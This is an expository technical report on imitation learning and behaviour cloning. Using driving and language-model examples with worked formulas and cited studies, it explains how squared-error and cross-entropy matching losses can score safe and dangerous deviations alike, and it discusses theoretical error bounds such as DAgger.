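# Loss symmetry in imitation learning: why matching an expert's labels does not encode safety

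## How a learner is trained to copy an expert

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a learner a skill using examples from an expert. The expert is usually a person, and the learner is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Engineers use it for self-driving cars and for robots that move among people, and AI companies use a form of it to teach language models to answer questions. Training scores the learner on how closely its choices match the expert's. The basic score has no term for harm, and some common versions penalise a harmless departure from the expert as heavily as a disastrous one.

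The main alternative to imitation is reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries actions and a formula rewards or penalises the results. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone has to write that formula, that an optimiser can exploit its flaws, and that trying things out can be costly or unsafe. Showing a machine what to do is often easier. In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) chose imitation for a wheeled robot on a crowded campus because trial and error would have meant running into pedestrians, and because the social norms of walking in a crowd are difficult to put into a reward formula.

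### Situations, actions and labels

A human driver coming up behind a cyclist might brake gently and steer a little to the left, while software records the situation and the driver's action. The *situation* (researchers also say "state") is the information the learner receives at that moment. In *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026), it consists of a bird's-eye-view image of the surroundings and a few numbers about the car's state. The *action* is a pair of numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering. The recorded action is called the *expert label*. A *demonstration* is a whole recorded drive, which contains a long sequence of situations and labels. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that maps any situation to an action or to probabilities over actions.

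The same terms apply to text. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the choice of the next token from the model's vocabulary. Suppose the prompt is "How many 500 mg paracetamol tablets may a healthy adult take at once?" and the expert's written answer begins with "Two". Then "Two" is the expert label for that situation, the full answer is the demonstration, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every token it could write next.

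The expert can be a human operator, a scripted controller or another trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The label records what the expert did, whether or not it was right. People give noisy and imperfect demonstrations, so a robot trained on them in the standard way also learns to imitate the mistakes (*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, 2025).

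### Behaviour cloning step by step

The simplest kind of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*, which treats copying as an ordinary prediction problem. Gammelli and colleagues list four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model for the policy, choose a loss, and minimise it. A loss is a number that grows as the policy's output moves away from the expert label.

In practice the engineers first break the demonstrations up into separate pairs of situation and label. With $M$ pairs $(s_j, a_j)$, policy parameters $\theta$, policy output $f(s_j, \theta)$ and loss $\ell$, training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

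$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j,\, f(s_j, \theta)\big)$$

The search uses gradient descent. The computer works out how the average would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats, normally using a small random batch of pairs each time. Han and colleagues needed about two million such steps. No robot has to move during training, which is much of the method's appeal, but this also means that the average covers only situations in the recordings.

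For continuous actions such as steering, the usual loss is the *squared error*, the squared distance between the label $a$ and the predicted action $\mu(s,\theta)$:

$$\ell = \lVert a - \mu(s,\theta) \rVert^2$$

Say the driver behind the cyclist chose an acceleration of −1.0 metres per second squared and a steering angle of 0.10 radians to the left, and the network outputs −0.6 and 0.05. The errors are 0.4 and 0.05, so the loss is $0.4^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.16 + 0.0025 = 0.1625$. Some researchers also divide by the number of action components, as in *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which here gives 0.08125. Almost all of the loss comes from the acceleration because of the choice of units. Unless the engineers rescale the two quantities, steering errors add little to the loss, whatever is to the left of the car.

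For discrete actions such as tokens, the policy's output is a list of probabilities, and the usual loss is the *cross-entropy*. When each label is a single action it reduces to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to that label:

$$\ell = -\ln \pi(a \mid s, \theta)$$

If the language model gives "Two" a probability of 0.7, the loss is $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$, however the model spreads the remaining 0.3 over other answers. A probability of 1 would reduce the loss to zero, and a probability of 0.1 would raise it to about 2.3. Santana derives the formula from maximum likelihood, the statistical principle of choosing the parameters that make the expert's recorded choices as probable as possible. Treating the pairs as independent makes the quantity to maximise a product of probabilities, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximising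 into minimising.

Developers of language models call this procedure supervised fine-tuning. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes it as akin to behaviour cloning, and the two are mathematically similar. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the loss for a whole answer as the sum of the cross-entropies of its tokens, where the target at each position puts probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other. The loss normally excludes the prompt, because the model is meant to learn to answer the question, not repeat it. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which studies models that operate websites, averages the loss over the tokens and points out that every target token therefore has the same weight, whether it belongs to an action the agent will carry out or to filler in its written reasoning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*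 (2025) describes the same equal weighting in terms of reinforcement learning, where an action's "advantage" measures how much better it is than the policy's average action in that situation. Supervised fine-tuning amounts to fixing the advantage at 1 for every demonstrated token.

Squared error and cross-entropy are both *matching losses*: each depends only on how the learner's output compares with the expert label.

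### Why training uses a stand-in

The matching loss is a *surrogate objective*, a quantity that training optimises in place of the one that matters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the true cost of an action may be unknown or unobserved, so the learner minimises an observed surrogate instead. Theorists then work out what a small surrogate loss implies about the true cost. The paper adds that the two can coincide, for instance when the whole aim is to predict what an expert will choose. Predicting the expert is not the whole aim of a self-driving car or a medical chatbot.

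Training on harm directly is difficult for several reasons, the plainest being that serious harm is rare. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, put the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death for about every 91 million miles. Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reported a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. Labels accumulate much faster. Han and colleagues collected 400,000 steps of data in 11 hours with their robot, or roughly ten a second. A car that logged data at that rate while averaging 30 miles per hour would collect about 110 billion labels for each road death at the 2025 rate. Less severe events are more common, but according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), road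 testing would take hundreds of millions or billions of miles to gather enough of them to be useful, even counting near misses.

The rarity of safety-critical cases slows data collection and also makes gradient estimates noisier. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, compare a gradient estimated from all the data with one estimated from the safety-critical cases alone. They assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and that the typical size of a case's contribution does not depend on whether the case is safety-critical. If one case in a million is safety-critical, the variance of the estimate from all the data is then at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng grant that real training meets these conditions only approximately, but the direction of the effect is still clear enough. They also point out that as the system becomes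 safer, it has fewer safety-critical cases to learn from.

Harm is also hard to differentiate. Gradient descent uses the change in the score when a parameter moves slightly, but a collision either happens or does not. Most small changes in steering don't alter that outcome, so the slope is zero, except at the point of contact, where the score jumps. *CarPlanner* (2025), a planner for self-driving cars, therefore classes collision avoidance and staying on the drivable area as non-differentiable metrics. Engineers can build smooth substitutes, but these can cause other problems. In the *CarPlanner* experiments, a smooth penalty for leaving the drivable area improved that measure in an open-loop test, which scores the planner's outputs without letting them change what happens next. The same penalty made driving worse in a closed-loop test, where the planner's actions determine the situations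 it meets.

Records of expert behavior contain the expert's action in every row, but they contain less information about consequences. A driving log shows what the driver did and what followed, but not what would have followed if the driver had swerved right. A file of model answers usually doesn't even show what readers did after reading them.

### Cost, cost-to-go and risk

A matching loss replaces the *cost* $C(s,a)$, which is the expected immediate harm, or other undesired result, of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Ross and colleagues scale the cost to lie between 0 and 1.

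Immediate cost is a poor guide to danger, because a car that has just pulled out before a blind bend has not yet hit anything. The *cost-to-go*, which researchers write as $Q$, takes in the future. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, define $Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ as the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ for the remaining $t-1$ steps:

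$$Q_t^{\pi}(s,a) = C(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} C\big(s_k, \pi(s_k)\big)\right]$$

where $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the situations that come next. Their own illustration is a road beside a cliff. An action that leaves even the expert unable to avoid going over has a high cost-to-go while all four wheels are still on the tarmac. The superscript $\pi$ matters, too. The same action can have a low cost-to-go if a skilled driver takes over afterwards and a high one if a clumsy learner does. When researchers count rewards instead of costs, they call the corresponding quantity a value.

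A *feasible action* is any action, safe or unsafe, that the learner is able and permitted to take in a situation. A car's steering and brakes have physical limits, and its software may impose tighter ones. Within those limits, turning into the cyclist and passing wide are both feasible. For a language model, every token in the vocabulary is feasible unless the developer blocks it.

Cost-to-go is an average, so it doesn't show how harm is distributed. Suppose that pulling onto the verge always scratches the paint, at a cost of 0.001. Overtaking before the bend costs nothing 999 times in 1,000, but one time in 1,000 it ends in a head-on collision, at a cost of 1. Both actions have a cost-to-go of 0.001, but they differ in their *risk profile*, the probability distribution of harm that follows from an action or a policy, including its rare worst outcomes.

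In statistics, "risk" means expected loss, whatever the loss measures, and "empirical risk" is the average loss over the training data. Li and colleagues use the term this way for a behaviour-cloned controller, so their empirical risk is the average matching loss. They define safety separately, through constraints on the system's state, such as a room temperature between 20 and 26 °C. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses "risk" in the everyday sense, to mean the probability that the car's planned path ends in a collision, whereas the imitation loss is the distance between that path and the recorded one. From here on, this report uses "risk" to mean danger.

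With the terms in place, the question is easy to state. Does a low matching loss show that the learner is safe?

Careful copying can make a robot much safer, even without a penalty for collisions. Han and colleagues kept their recordings fixed and changed only how the robot learned from them, for instance by adding mirror-image copies of each scene and by altering the network and its optimiser. In simulated crowds, collisions fell from 0.06 to 0.01 per metre and the success rate rose from 28% to 98%. But *ReCogDrive* (2025) reports that a driving planner trained by imitation closely matched expert trajectories and still frequently collided or left the drivable area. *SilentWAM* (2026) explains that imitation minimises trajectory error without directly optimising measures such as collision avoidance, and it trains its planner further with simulator rewards.

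Han and colleagues noticed a version of the problem in their own data, 73% of which showed the robot following its planned path while the human operator left the automatic controller alone. They observe that a policy could therefore reach a fairly low average loss without taking account of the people around the robot.

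## How equal losses can hide unequal danger

For the campus robot, a low average could hide the few situations that mattered. A matching loss can also hide danger within a single situation. *DAP* (Yer, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated-driving planner that drifts to the left or right of the expert's path. The two drifts have almost the same training loss, but the left one keeps a wider safety buffer while the right one ends in a collision with another vehicle. Yer and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call loss symmetry.

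### What it means for a loss to be blind

Let $a$ be the expert label in situation $s$, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be two feasible actions. A matching loss $\ell$ is *blind* between them when

$$\ell(a, a_1) = \ell(a, a_2) \quad \text{although} \quad C(s, a_1) \neq C(s, a_2)$$

If the harm comes later, the cost-to-go $Q$ replaces the immediate cost $C$. If the policy outputs probabilities, the comparison is between two policies, and the loss fails to distinguish them when their losses are equal but their expected costs differ. Exact ties are rare with continuous actions such as steering, so in practice the concern is that a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in cost.

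Loss symmetry depends only on the formula, so squared error penalizes equal errors in opposite directions equally wherever the car is. Blindness also depends on the surroundings. On an empty airfield, drifting left is no more dangerous than drifting right, so the symmetry hides no difference in danger. Blindness depends on how one measures harm, too. In the earlier example, pulling onto the verge and overtaking before the blind bend had the same cost-to-go, so a loss that scored them equally would not be blind by the definition above. For anyone concerned with rare disasters, comparing risk profiles is better than comparing averages, and it will reveal more blindness, never less.

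A loss can disregard the direction of an error, the kind of error, or the scale at which an error becomes dangerous.

### Direction: stopping early and stopping late

Suppose the expert stops 3 m behind a stationary car. One planner stops 4 m earlier, leaving a 7 m gap. Another plans to stop 4 m later, 1 m past the other car's rear bumper, so it hits the car. The squared error is $(-4)^2 = 4^2 = 16$ for both planners, and the absolute error is 4. The gradients are also equal in size, so training corrects the crash no more strongly than the overcautious stop.

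A small change to the numbers replaces the tie with a better score for the crash than for the safe stop. Contact begins when the planner stops 3 m late. A planner that stops 3.5 m late crashes with a squared error of 12.25, while one that stops safely 4 m early has a squared error of 16.

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same problem with an emergency-braking example. A planned trajectory that runs ahead of the human driver's may cause a rear-end collision, while one that lags behind tends to be safe, yet mean squared error penalises both equally. Lagging behind is not always safe, since a car that stops far too early can be hit from behind. The example illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate how often it causes crashes.

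A loss on probabilities can have the same symmetry as squared error. The planner in *DriveDPO* chooses from 8,192 ready-made trajectories. The imitation part of its training target gives each trajectory a probability that falls with its straight-line distance from the human's trajectory. Two candidates at the same distance therefore get the same probability from this part, even if one stops short of the car in front and the other runs into it.

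Directional symmetry can also make a planner brake too late when the recordings leave the right decision uncertain. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that braking situations tend to have two possible futures, one where the vehicle stops and one where it carries on. They explain that training with a symmetric loss yields the median of the possible futures, which delays braking.

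To see why, take a set of scenes that look alike to the planner. In 40% of them the expert stops after 10 m, and in the other 60% the expert carries on and covers 30 m. If the planner predicts a distance $x$ between 10 and 30, its expected absolute error is

$$0.4\,(x - 10) + 0.6\,(30 - x) = 14 - 0.2x$$

The expected loss falls all the way to $x = 30$, so the planner learns to carry on despite a 40% chance that the expert would have stopped. It learns to stop only when that chance exceeds one half, because the loss counts a metre too far the same as a metre too short. Most drivers would brake at a much lower probability.

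Wang and colleagues use an asymmetric loss that lowers the threshold to 0.2, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Removing the asymmetric loss cut the driving score by 4.3 points on a set of difficult simulated routes, which is within statistical noise. Only 4 of the 52 routes included emergency braking, so the test had little power to detect a benefit there.

### Kind: a safe swerve and a fatal one

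Cross-entropy with a single label has a different problem, which is that it ignores how the policy divides the remaining probability among the other actions, as in the paracetamol example. Suppose the car in front stops suddenly and the expert brakes. The driver could also have swerved onto an empty shoulder, with a harm score of 1 for the fright and scuffed tyres, or into oncoming traffic, with a harm score of 100.

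| | Cost | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake (the expert label) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Swerve onto the empty shoulder | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Swerve into oncoming traffic | 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Cross-entropy loss | | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Expected cost | | 1.09 | 9.01 |

Both policies have a loss of $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.105$, but policy B is about eight times as dangerous. Other policies with the same loss can differ even more. When a policy gives braking a probability of 0.90, its expected harm can range from 0.10, if the rest goes to the shoulder, to 10, if it all goes to oncoming traffic.

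A policy can have a higher loss and still be safer. A policy that brakes with probability 0.80 and otherwise takes the shoulder has a loss of 0.223, more than twice that of either A or B, but its expected cost is only 0.20.

Although the two policies have equal losses, further training changes them differently. In a typical network, which converts a raw score for each action into a probability, a gradient step lowers the score of every unlabelled action in proportion to its current probability. Training therefore lowers the score for steering into oncoming traffic nine times as much in policy B as in policy A, but only because that action is more probable in B. In policy A, the same rule lowers the score for steering onto the harmless shoulder nine times as much as the score for steering into oncoming traffic.

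How much this matters depends on how the system uses its probabilities. A car that always takes the most probable action would brake under either policy. A system that samples, as language models often do, would take policy B's fatal option 9 times in 100. But taking the most probable action does not prevent the problem when the policy is unsure. With probabilities of 0.30 for braking, 0.36 for the shoulder and 0.34 for oncoming traffic, the car goes onto the shoulder. If the last two probabilities are swapped, it goes into oncoming traffic, and the loss is still 1.204.

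Cross-entropy also ignores how far a predicted action is from the label, which squared error takes into account. In Yer and colleagues' planner, each action is a single token representing a range of path curvature and a range of acceleration. If the label is firm braking, slightly firmer braking and full throttle both count only as tokens other than the label. Yer and colleagues therefore describe feasible trajectories as "loss-equivalent" under both token cross-entropy and squared error on a path's waypoints.

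#### What a varied expert adds

So far each situation has had one label. If experts act differently in the same situation, and the data contain many of their choices, cross-entropy becomes more informative. Suppose that experts brake in 90% of cases, take the shoulder in 10% and never swerve into oncoming traffic. The average loss for policy A is then

$$0.9 \times (-\ln 0.90) + 0.1 \times (-\ln 0.09) \approx 0.336$$

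Policy B's average loss is about 0.555 because B gives so little probability to the shoulder. The policy that reproduces the experts' frequencies has the lowest possible average loss, 0.325.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give the general result that, with unlimited data, the expected log loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution and the policy's. The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. Expected log loss therefore identifies the expert's whole distribution of actions, including the rare ones, while squared error on a single predicted action identifies only the average.

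This partly solves the problem. Road scenes rarely repeat exactly, so most have one label each, and the network has to use similar scenes to infer how expert behaviour varies. A also scores better than B only because these experts use the shoulder more often than the oncoming lane, not because the loss accounts for danger. If they always braked, A and B would tie again, however many recordings there were. In general, moving leftover probability between any two actions that the expert never takes does not change even the expected loss.

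### Scale: small errors near an edge

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in danger. An expert might keep a car's left wheels 0.3 m inside the centre line while a lorry approaches in the other lane. A planner that drifts 0.29 m to the left of the expert's path stays in its lane, with a squared error of 0.084. If it drifts 0.31 m, it crosses the line, but the squared error rises only to 0.096. Even a drift of 0.4 m gives a squared error of just 0.16. A planner that follows the expert's path perfectly but runs 2 m behind on a clear road has a squared error of 4, which is 25 times larger, although nobody would notice the delay.

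Shang and colleagues' overtaking case is an example. A trajectory that differs only slightly from the human driver's can leave the lane and cause a collision, but imitation learning gives it a low penalty because it is so similar to the demonstration.

Their experiments loosely fit that account. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a simulator scores four seconds of planned driving while the other traffic moves as recorded. On a scale where the human drivers score 100, their planner, when trained by imitation alone, scored 97.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 91.2 for staying within the drivable area. However, a planner might leave the road for other reasons, such as failing to recognise where the edge is.

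In *DRIFT*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a planner trained with absolute error. They call the loss "weakly sensitive" to the edges of the drivable area, especially on narrow roads, and report occasional waypoints slightly off the road. To correct this, they added a penalty for going near or over the edge.

The penalty made little difference. Without it, the planner's drivable-area score on NAVSIM stayed at 97.6, and its overall driving score fell from 89.6 to 89.4. The planner also got map information from the component that proposes candidate paths, which had trained on trajectories that fitted the road layout. With that component also removed, the drivable-area score was still 97.2.

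That is six points better than the imitation-only version of *DriveDPO*. The comparison is rough because the two planners have different networks, but it suggests that more precise copying can prevent many of these errors even though the loss has no term for the road's edge. When deviations are fewer and smaller, they cross that edge less often.

### Averaging over several good actions

Sometimes the loss ranks a dangerous action above the safe ones, and better training makes the policy more certain to choose it. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle 2 m to the left in half of the recordings and 2 m to the right in the other half. A policy must output a single sideways position $m$, with the obstacle at zero. Its expected squared error is

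$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m + 2)^2 = m^2 + 4$$

The expected loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where the policy drives straight into the obstacle. It is 4 there, compared with 8 for either of the expert's own routes.

Squared error distinguishes the actions in this case but ranks them in the wrong order. Absolute error has an expected value of 2 at every position between the two routes, including the obstacle, so it does not distinguish them.

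Yer and colleagues attribute both averaging and the arbitrary choice of one option to the ambiguity and symmetry of the loss. Averaging also requires a policy that can output only one action per situation. If the policy instead gives probabilities to "left", "straight" and "right", cross-entropy is lowest when left and right each get one half and straight gets zero.

Datres and colleagues tested this in four simulated navigation tasks, which offered 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes around obstacles. Each policy received one image and then had to commit to an entire path. The policy that predicted a single path by regression learned the average of the routes, which was invalid, and failed every time on all four tasks. It also failed every time with a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. A different policy learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the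 time, so a policy could succeed by committing to one good action without reproducing the expert's full variety.

Policies that can represent several routes avoid the average path but may still produce bad paths between the routes. Datres and colleagues studied generative policies, which turn random noise into actions. One succeeded in 100% of attempts with two routes and 99% with four, but in only 47% and 41% on the two tasks with sixteen. The failures come from how the policy turns noise into a path. If nearby noise values have to give similar paths, some values between those for two different routes will give a path between the routes, which may run through an obstacle.

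Averaging apparently does not often cause failures in the standard robot-manipulation benchmarks, which were not designed to show them. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct courses of action the demonstrations contain per situation, and found between 1.0 and 1.23 on five well-known simulated benchmarks. Regression remained competitive on those benchmarks.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 28 benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. When they gave regression policies the same network designs as generative ones, the two performed about equally on most tasks. Generative policies kept an advantage mainly on tasks that needed high precision, such as inserting one part into another.

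Pan and colleagues checked whether having several good actions in the same situation explained this remaining advantage. For one demanding insertion task, they replaced the generative policy's sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the samples had fallen into separate groups, the average should have failed badly, but success dropped only from 80% to 76%. They also collected new demonstrations from a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. The generative policies led by 78% to 58% on human demonstrations and by 72% to 64% on the new ones, so variety among the humans may explain part of the lead, but not all of it.

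Those results come from robot arms, and roads may offer clear alternatives more often. Xing and colleagues averaged 48 plausible plans point by point for each driving scene. The overall driving score fell from 89.6 to 85.1, and the score for keeping enough time before a possible collision fell from 94.6 to 90.8. The average replaced a learned component that also uses the scene and the navigation command, so blending incompatible manoeuvres may explain only part of the drop.

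### A different property with the same name

In research on noisy labels, "symmetric loss" has another meaning. Consider a classifier that sorts examples into two classes, and let $z$ be positive when it agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees, with a size that reflects its confidence. A loss is symmetric in this sense if, for some constant $K$ and every $z$,

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

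The sigmoid loss, $1/(1 + e^{z})$, is an example because its values at $z$ and $-z$ always add up to 1. It is 0.12 at $z = 2$ and 0.88 at $z = -2$. Squared error and ordinary cross-entropy don't qualify, because for both of them the sum grows as $z$ moves away from 0. If a loss with a constant sum $K$ also had the same value at $z$ and $-z$, it would equal $K/2$ everywhere, and a learner could learn nothing from it.

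The property is useful because it cancels out random mistakes in the labels. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the expected loss becomes

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this is the clean loss times a positive number, plus a constant. The classifier that does best on the noisy labels therefore also does best on the correct ones.

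Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use such losses in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* to train language models on pairs of answers, where an annotator has marked the better one. Annotators may err more in one direction, for instance by favouring answers from a particular model. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the protection still holds in this case. Swapping the two answers in a pair also swaps the label and leaves the comparison unchanged, so random swaps make errors equally likely in both directions.

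The same idea works in imitation learning when some of the demonstrators perform poorly. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) assume that more than half of the recorded data comes from an expert and the rest from someone less able. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and the policy learns to act in ways that the classifier attributes to the expert. They prove that, with a symmetric loss, the best policy is the expert's, provided the learner's own behaviour is always some mixture of expert and non-expert behaviour. The method can therefore filter out bad demonstrations without anyone marking them. But its loss has no term for harm, so if the classifier mistakes a fatal action and a clumsy one for the expert's with equal confidence, both mistakes add the same amount to the loss.

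## When copying is enough for safety and when it is not

Loss symmetry does no harm until the learner makes a mistake. A policy that always does what a safe driver would do is safe, even if the loss that trained it had no term for harm. The argument against relying on a matching loss therefore has several steps:

1. A perfect copy of a safe expert is safe.
2. Real learners do not copy perfectly.
3. The loss limits how much error there is, but not where it falls.
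4. Some errors cost far more than others.
5. So a policy can have a low loss and still be dangerous.

The conclusion concerns what can happen. Whether low-loss policies are often dangerous is a separate matter, which takes closed-loop tests to settle.

### A perfect copy of a safe expert

A perfect copy gives each action the same probability as the expert does in every situation that the expert's driving leads to. Because it also starts where the expert starts, it never reaches a situation that the expert could not have reached. If the car and the traffic respond in the same way, it has accidents at the same rate as the expert.

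This reasoning assumes that the expert and the learner have the same information. Suppose a driver sits high enough to see over parked vans, but the learner's camera is lower. At one van in 100 the driver sees a pedestrian about to step out, and brakes. At the other 99 the driver carries on. To the learner, all 100 scenes look the same. With unlimited recordings, cross-entropy is lowest when the learner brakes with probability 0.01 whether or not anyone is there, so it fails to brake for 99 pedestrians in 100. Its average loss is still only

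$$-0.01 \ln 0.01 - 0.99 \ln 0.99 \approx 0.056$$

and no policy with that view can get a lower one. Slowing down at every van would be safer, but the driver never needed to do that, so the recordings contain no example of it.

*A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the general rule. Let $A$ be the expert's action, $H$ the full information behind it, and $Z$ the part of that information that reaches the learner's policy. The average divergence between the expert's probabilities and the learner's cannot fall below $I(A; H \mid Z)$, which measures how much $H$ reveals about the action beyond what $Z$ reveals. More data and a larger policy network do not lower this floor. Wang and Yang derive the rule for a robot whose image processing discards information, but it also holds when the camera never captured the information. In the van example, the floor is the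 full 0.056.

In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) first tested the effect of such gaps in a maze. Their expert could see the goal from anywhere and walked straight to it, while the learner could see only its immediate surroundings. The learner needed to explore, which the expert never demonstrated, and behaviour cloning fell well short of reinforcement learning with the same restricted view. When the expert and the learner had equal views, whether full or restricted, cloning quickly reached the best possible score, so the shortfall came from the difference between the views rather than the restriction itself.

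Grislain and colleagues restricted what a simulated car could see while it learned from recordings of human drivers. They compared plain cloning with cloning that added a small penalty for collisions and leaving the road. Under the tightest restriction, a cone reaching 4 metres ahead, the policy with the penalty strayed further from the human path (an average divergence of 4.60, against 4.19 for plain cloning) but overlapped another vehicle in fewer time steps (3.70% against 5.73%). The poorer copy was safer by that measure, although the share of scenarios with at least one collision hardly changed (24.7% against 25.2%). In four of the six conditions, though, the policy with the penalty was closer to the human driver and also had fewer collisions, so greater safety did not usually require departing from the expert.

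### How small the error can get

Optimists about imitation learning expect that, with enough recordings and a large enough network, a learner's errors will shrink until it copies its expert almost perfectly and is almost as safe. Several theorems support a version of this view by bounding how much worse than the expert a learner can be, given how often it errs or how much data it had.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a drive of $T$ steps under policy $\pi$, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the drive's length:

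$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The extra cost can grow with the square of $T$ because one mistake can lead to many more. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the learner may face situations unlike any in the recordings, a change that researchers call *covariate shift*. The learner may then go wrong at every remaining step, for a total cost of up to $T$. Multiplying this cost by the chance of a mistake gives a bound of $T^2\varepsilon$. For a drive of 100 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, the extra cost could be as high as 10 out of a possible 100.

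Such compounding happens in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a learner that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Given the correct previous item, it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. When it uses its own previous prediction instead, a mistake carries forward until a second mistake cancels it. Their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, compared with one if mistakes did not compound.

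#### Letting the expert correct the learner

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A policy first trains on the expert's recordings. It then drives, and the expert labels the situations it gets into with the action that the expert would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. The guarantee for a policy $\pi$ that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it meets itself is

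$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can raise the expert's cost-to-go. DAgger's own bound has this form, plus a term that does not grow with $T$. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If one wrong action can start a disaster that even the expert could not stop, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for plain cloning.

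*How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the guarantee is useful only when every wrong action does little damage, which is often untrue in tasks where risk matters. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the tasks where people worry most about safety.

DAgger also scores agreement with the expert, though in different situations. This could fail badly on the cliff road that Ross and Bagnell use to illustrate cost-to-go. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert's label is to go straight on, which is easy to match. A learner that drove off at once could therefore agree with the expert for almost all of the remaining drive.

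#### A bound without the length of the drive

The best theoretical support for the optimist comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They study cloning with log loss, the cross-entropy loss that language models use, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. Written in costs, their result is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

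$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies that training chooses among, and $R$ is the range of the total cost of a drive. The length $T$ does not appear. If each step can cost up to 1, then $R$ can equal $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, not to its square. If only the final outcome counts, $R$ is fixed and length does not matter at all.

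Foster and colleagues avoid compounding in their proof by comparing whole drives rather than single steps. They consider the probability that the learner and the expert choose differently at least once in a drive. Both go through the same situations until they first differ, so this probability is the same whichever of them is driving. A drive that contains a difference is at most $R$ worse than it should be. Log loss can control differences between whole drives because its sum over a drive's steps is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of choices.

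In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow as the task got longer. Behaviour cloning can therefore avoid the rapid growth in error with task length that the older bound might suggest is inevitable.

But the theorem requires the candidate policies to include the expert's own, which is impossible if the expert acts on information that the learner lacks. If the expert's choices vary in the same situation, the guaranteed gap generally shrinks with the square root of the number of drives, so halving it takes four times as much data. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, explain that log loss also cannot give such a guarantee for a deterministic expert with continuous actions, such as exact steering angles. Engineers can round the angles into a limited set of tokens, but more data does not remove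 the error that rounding introduces. Cao and Xie prove that this error stays manageable if the system tends to damp small disturbances and the policy changes smoothly from one situation to the next.

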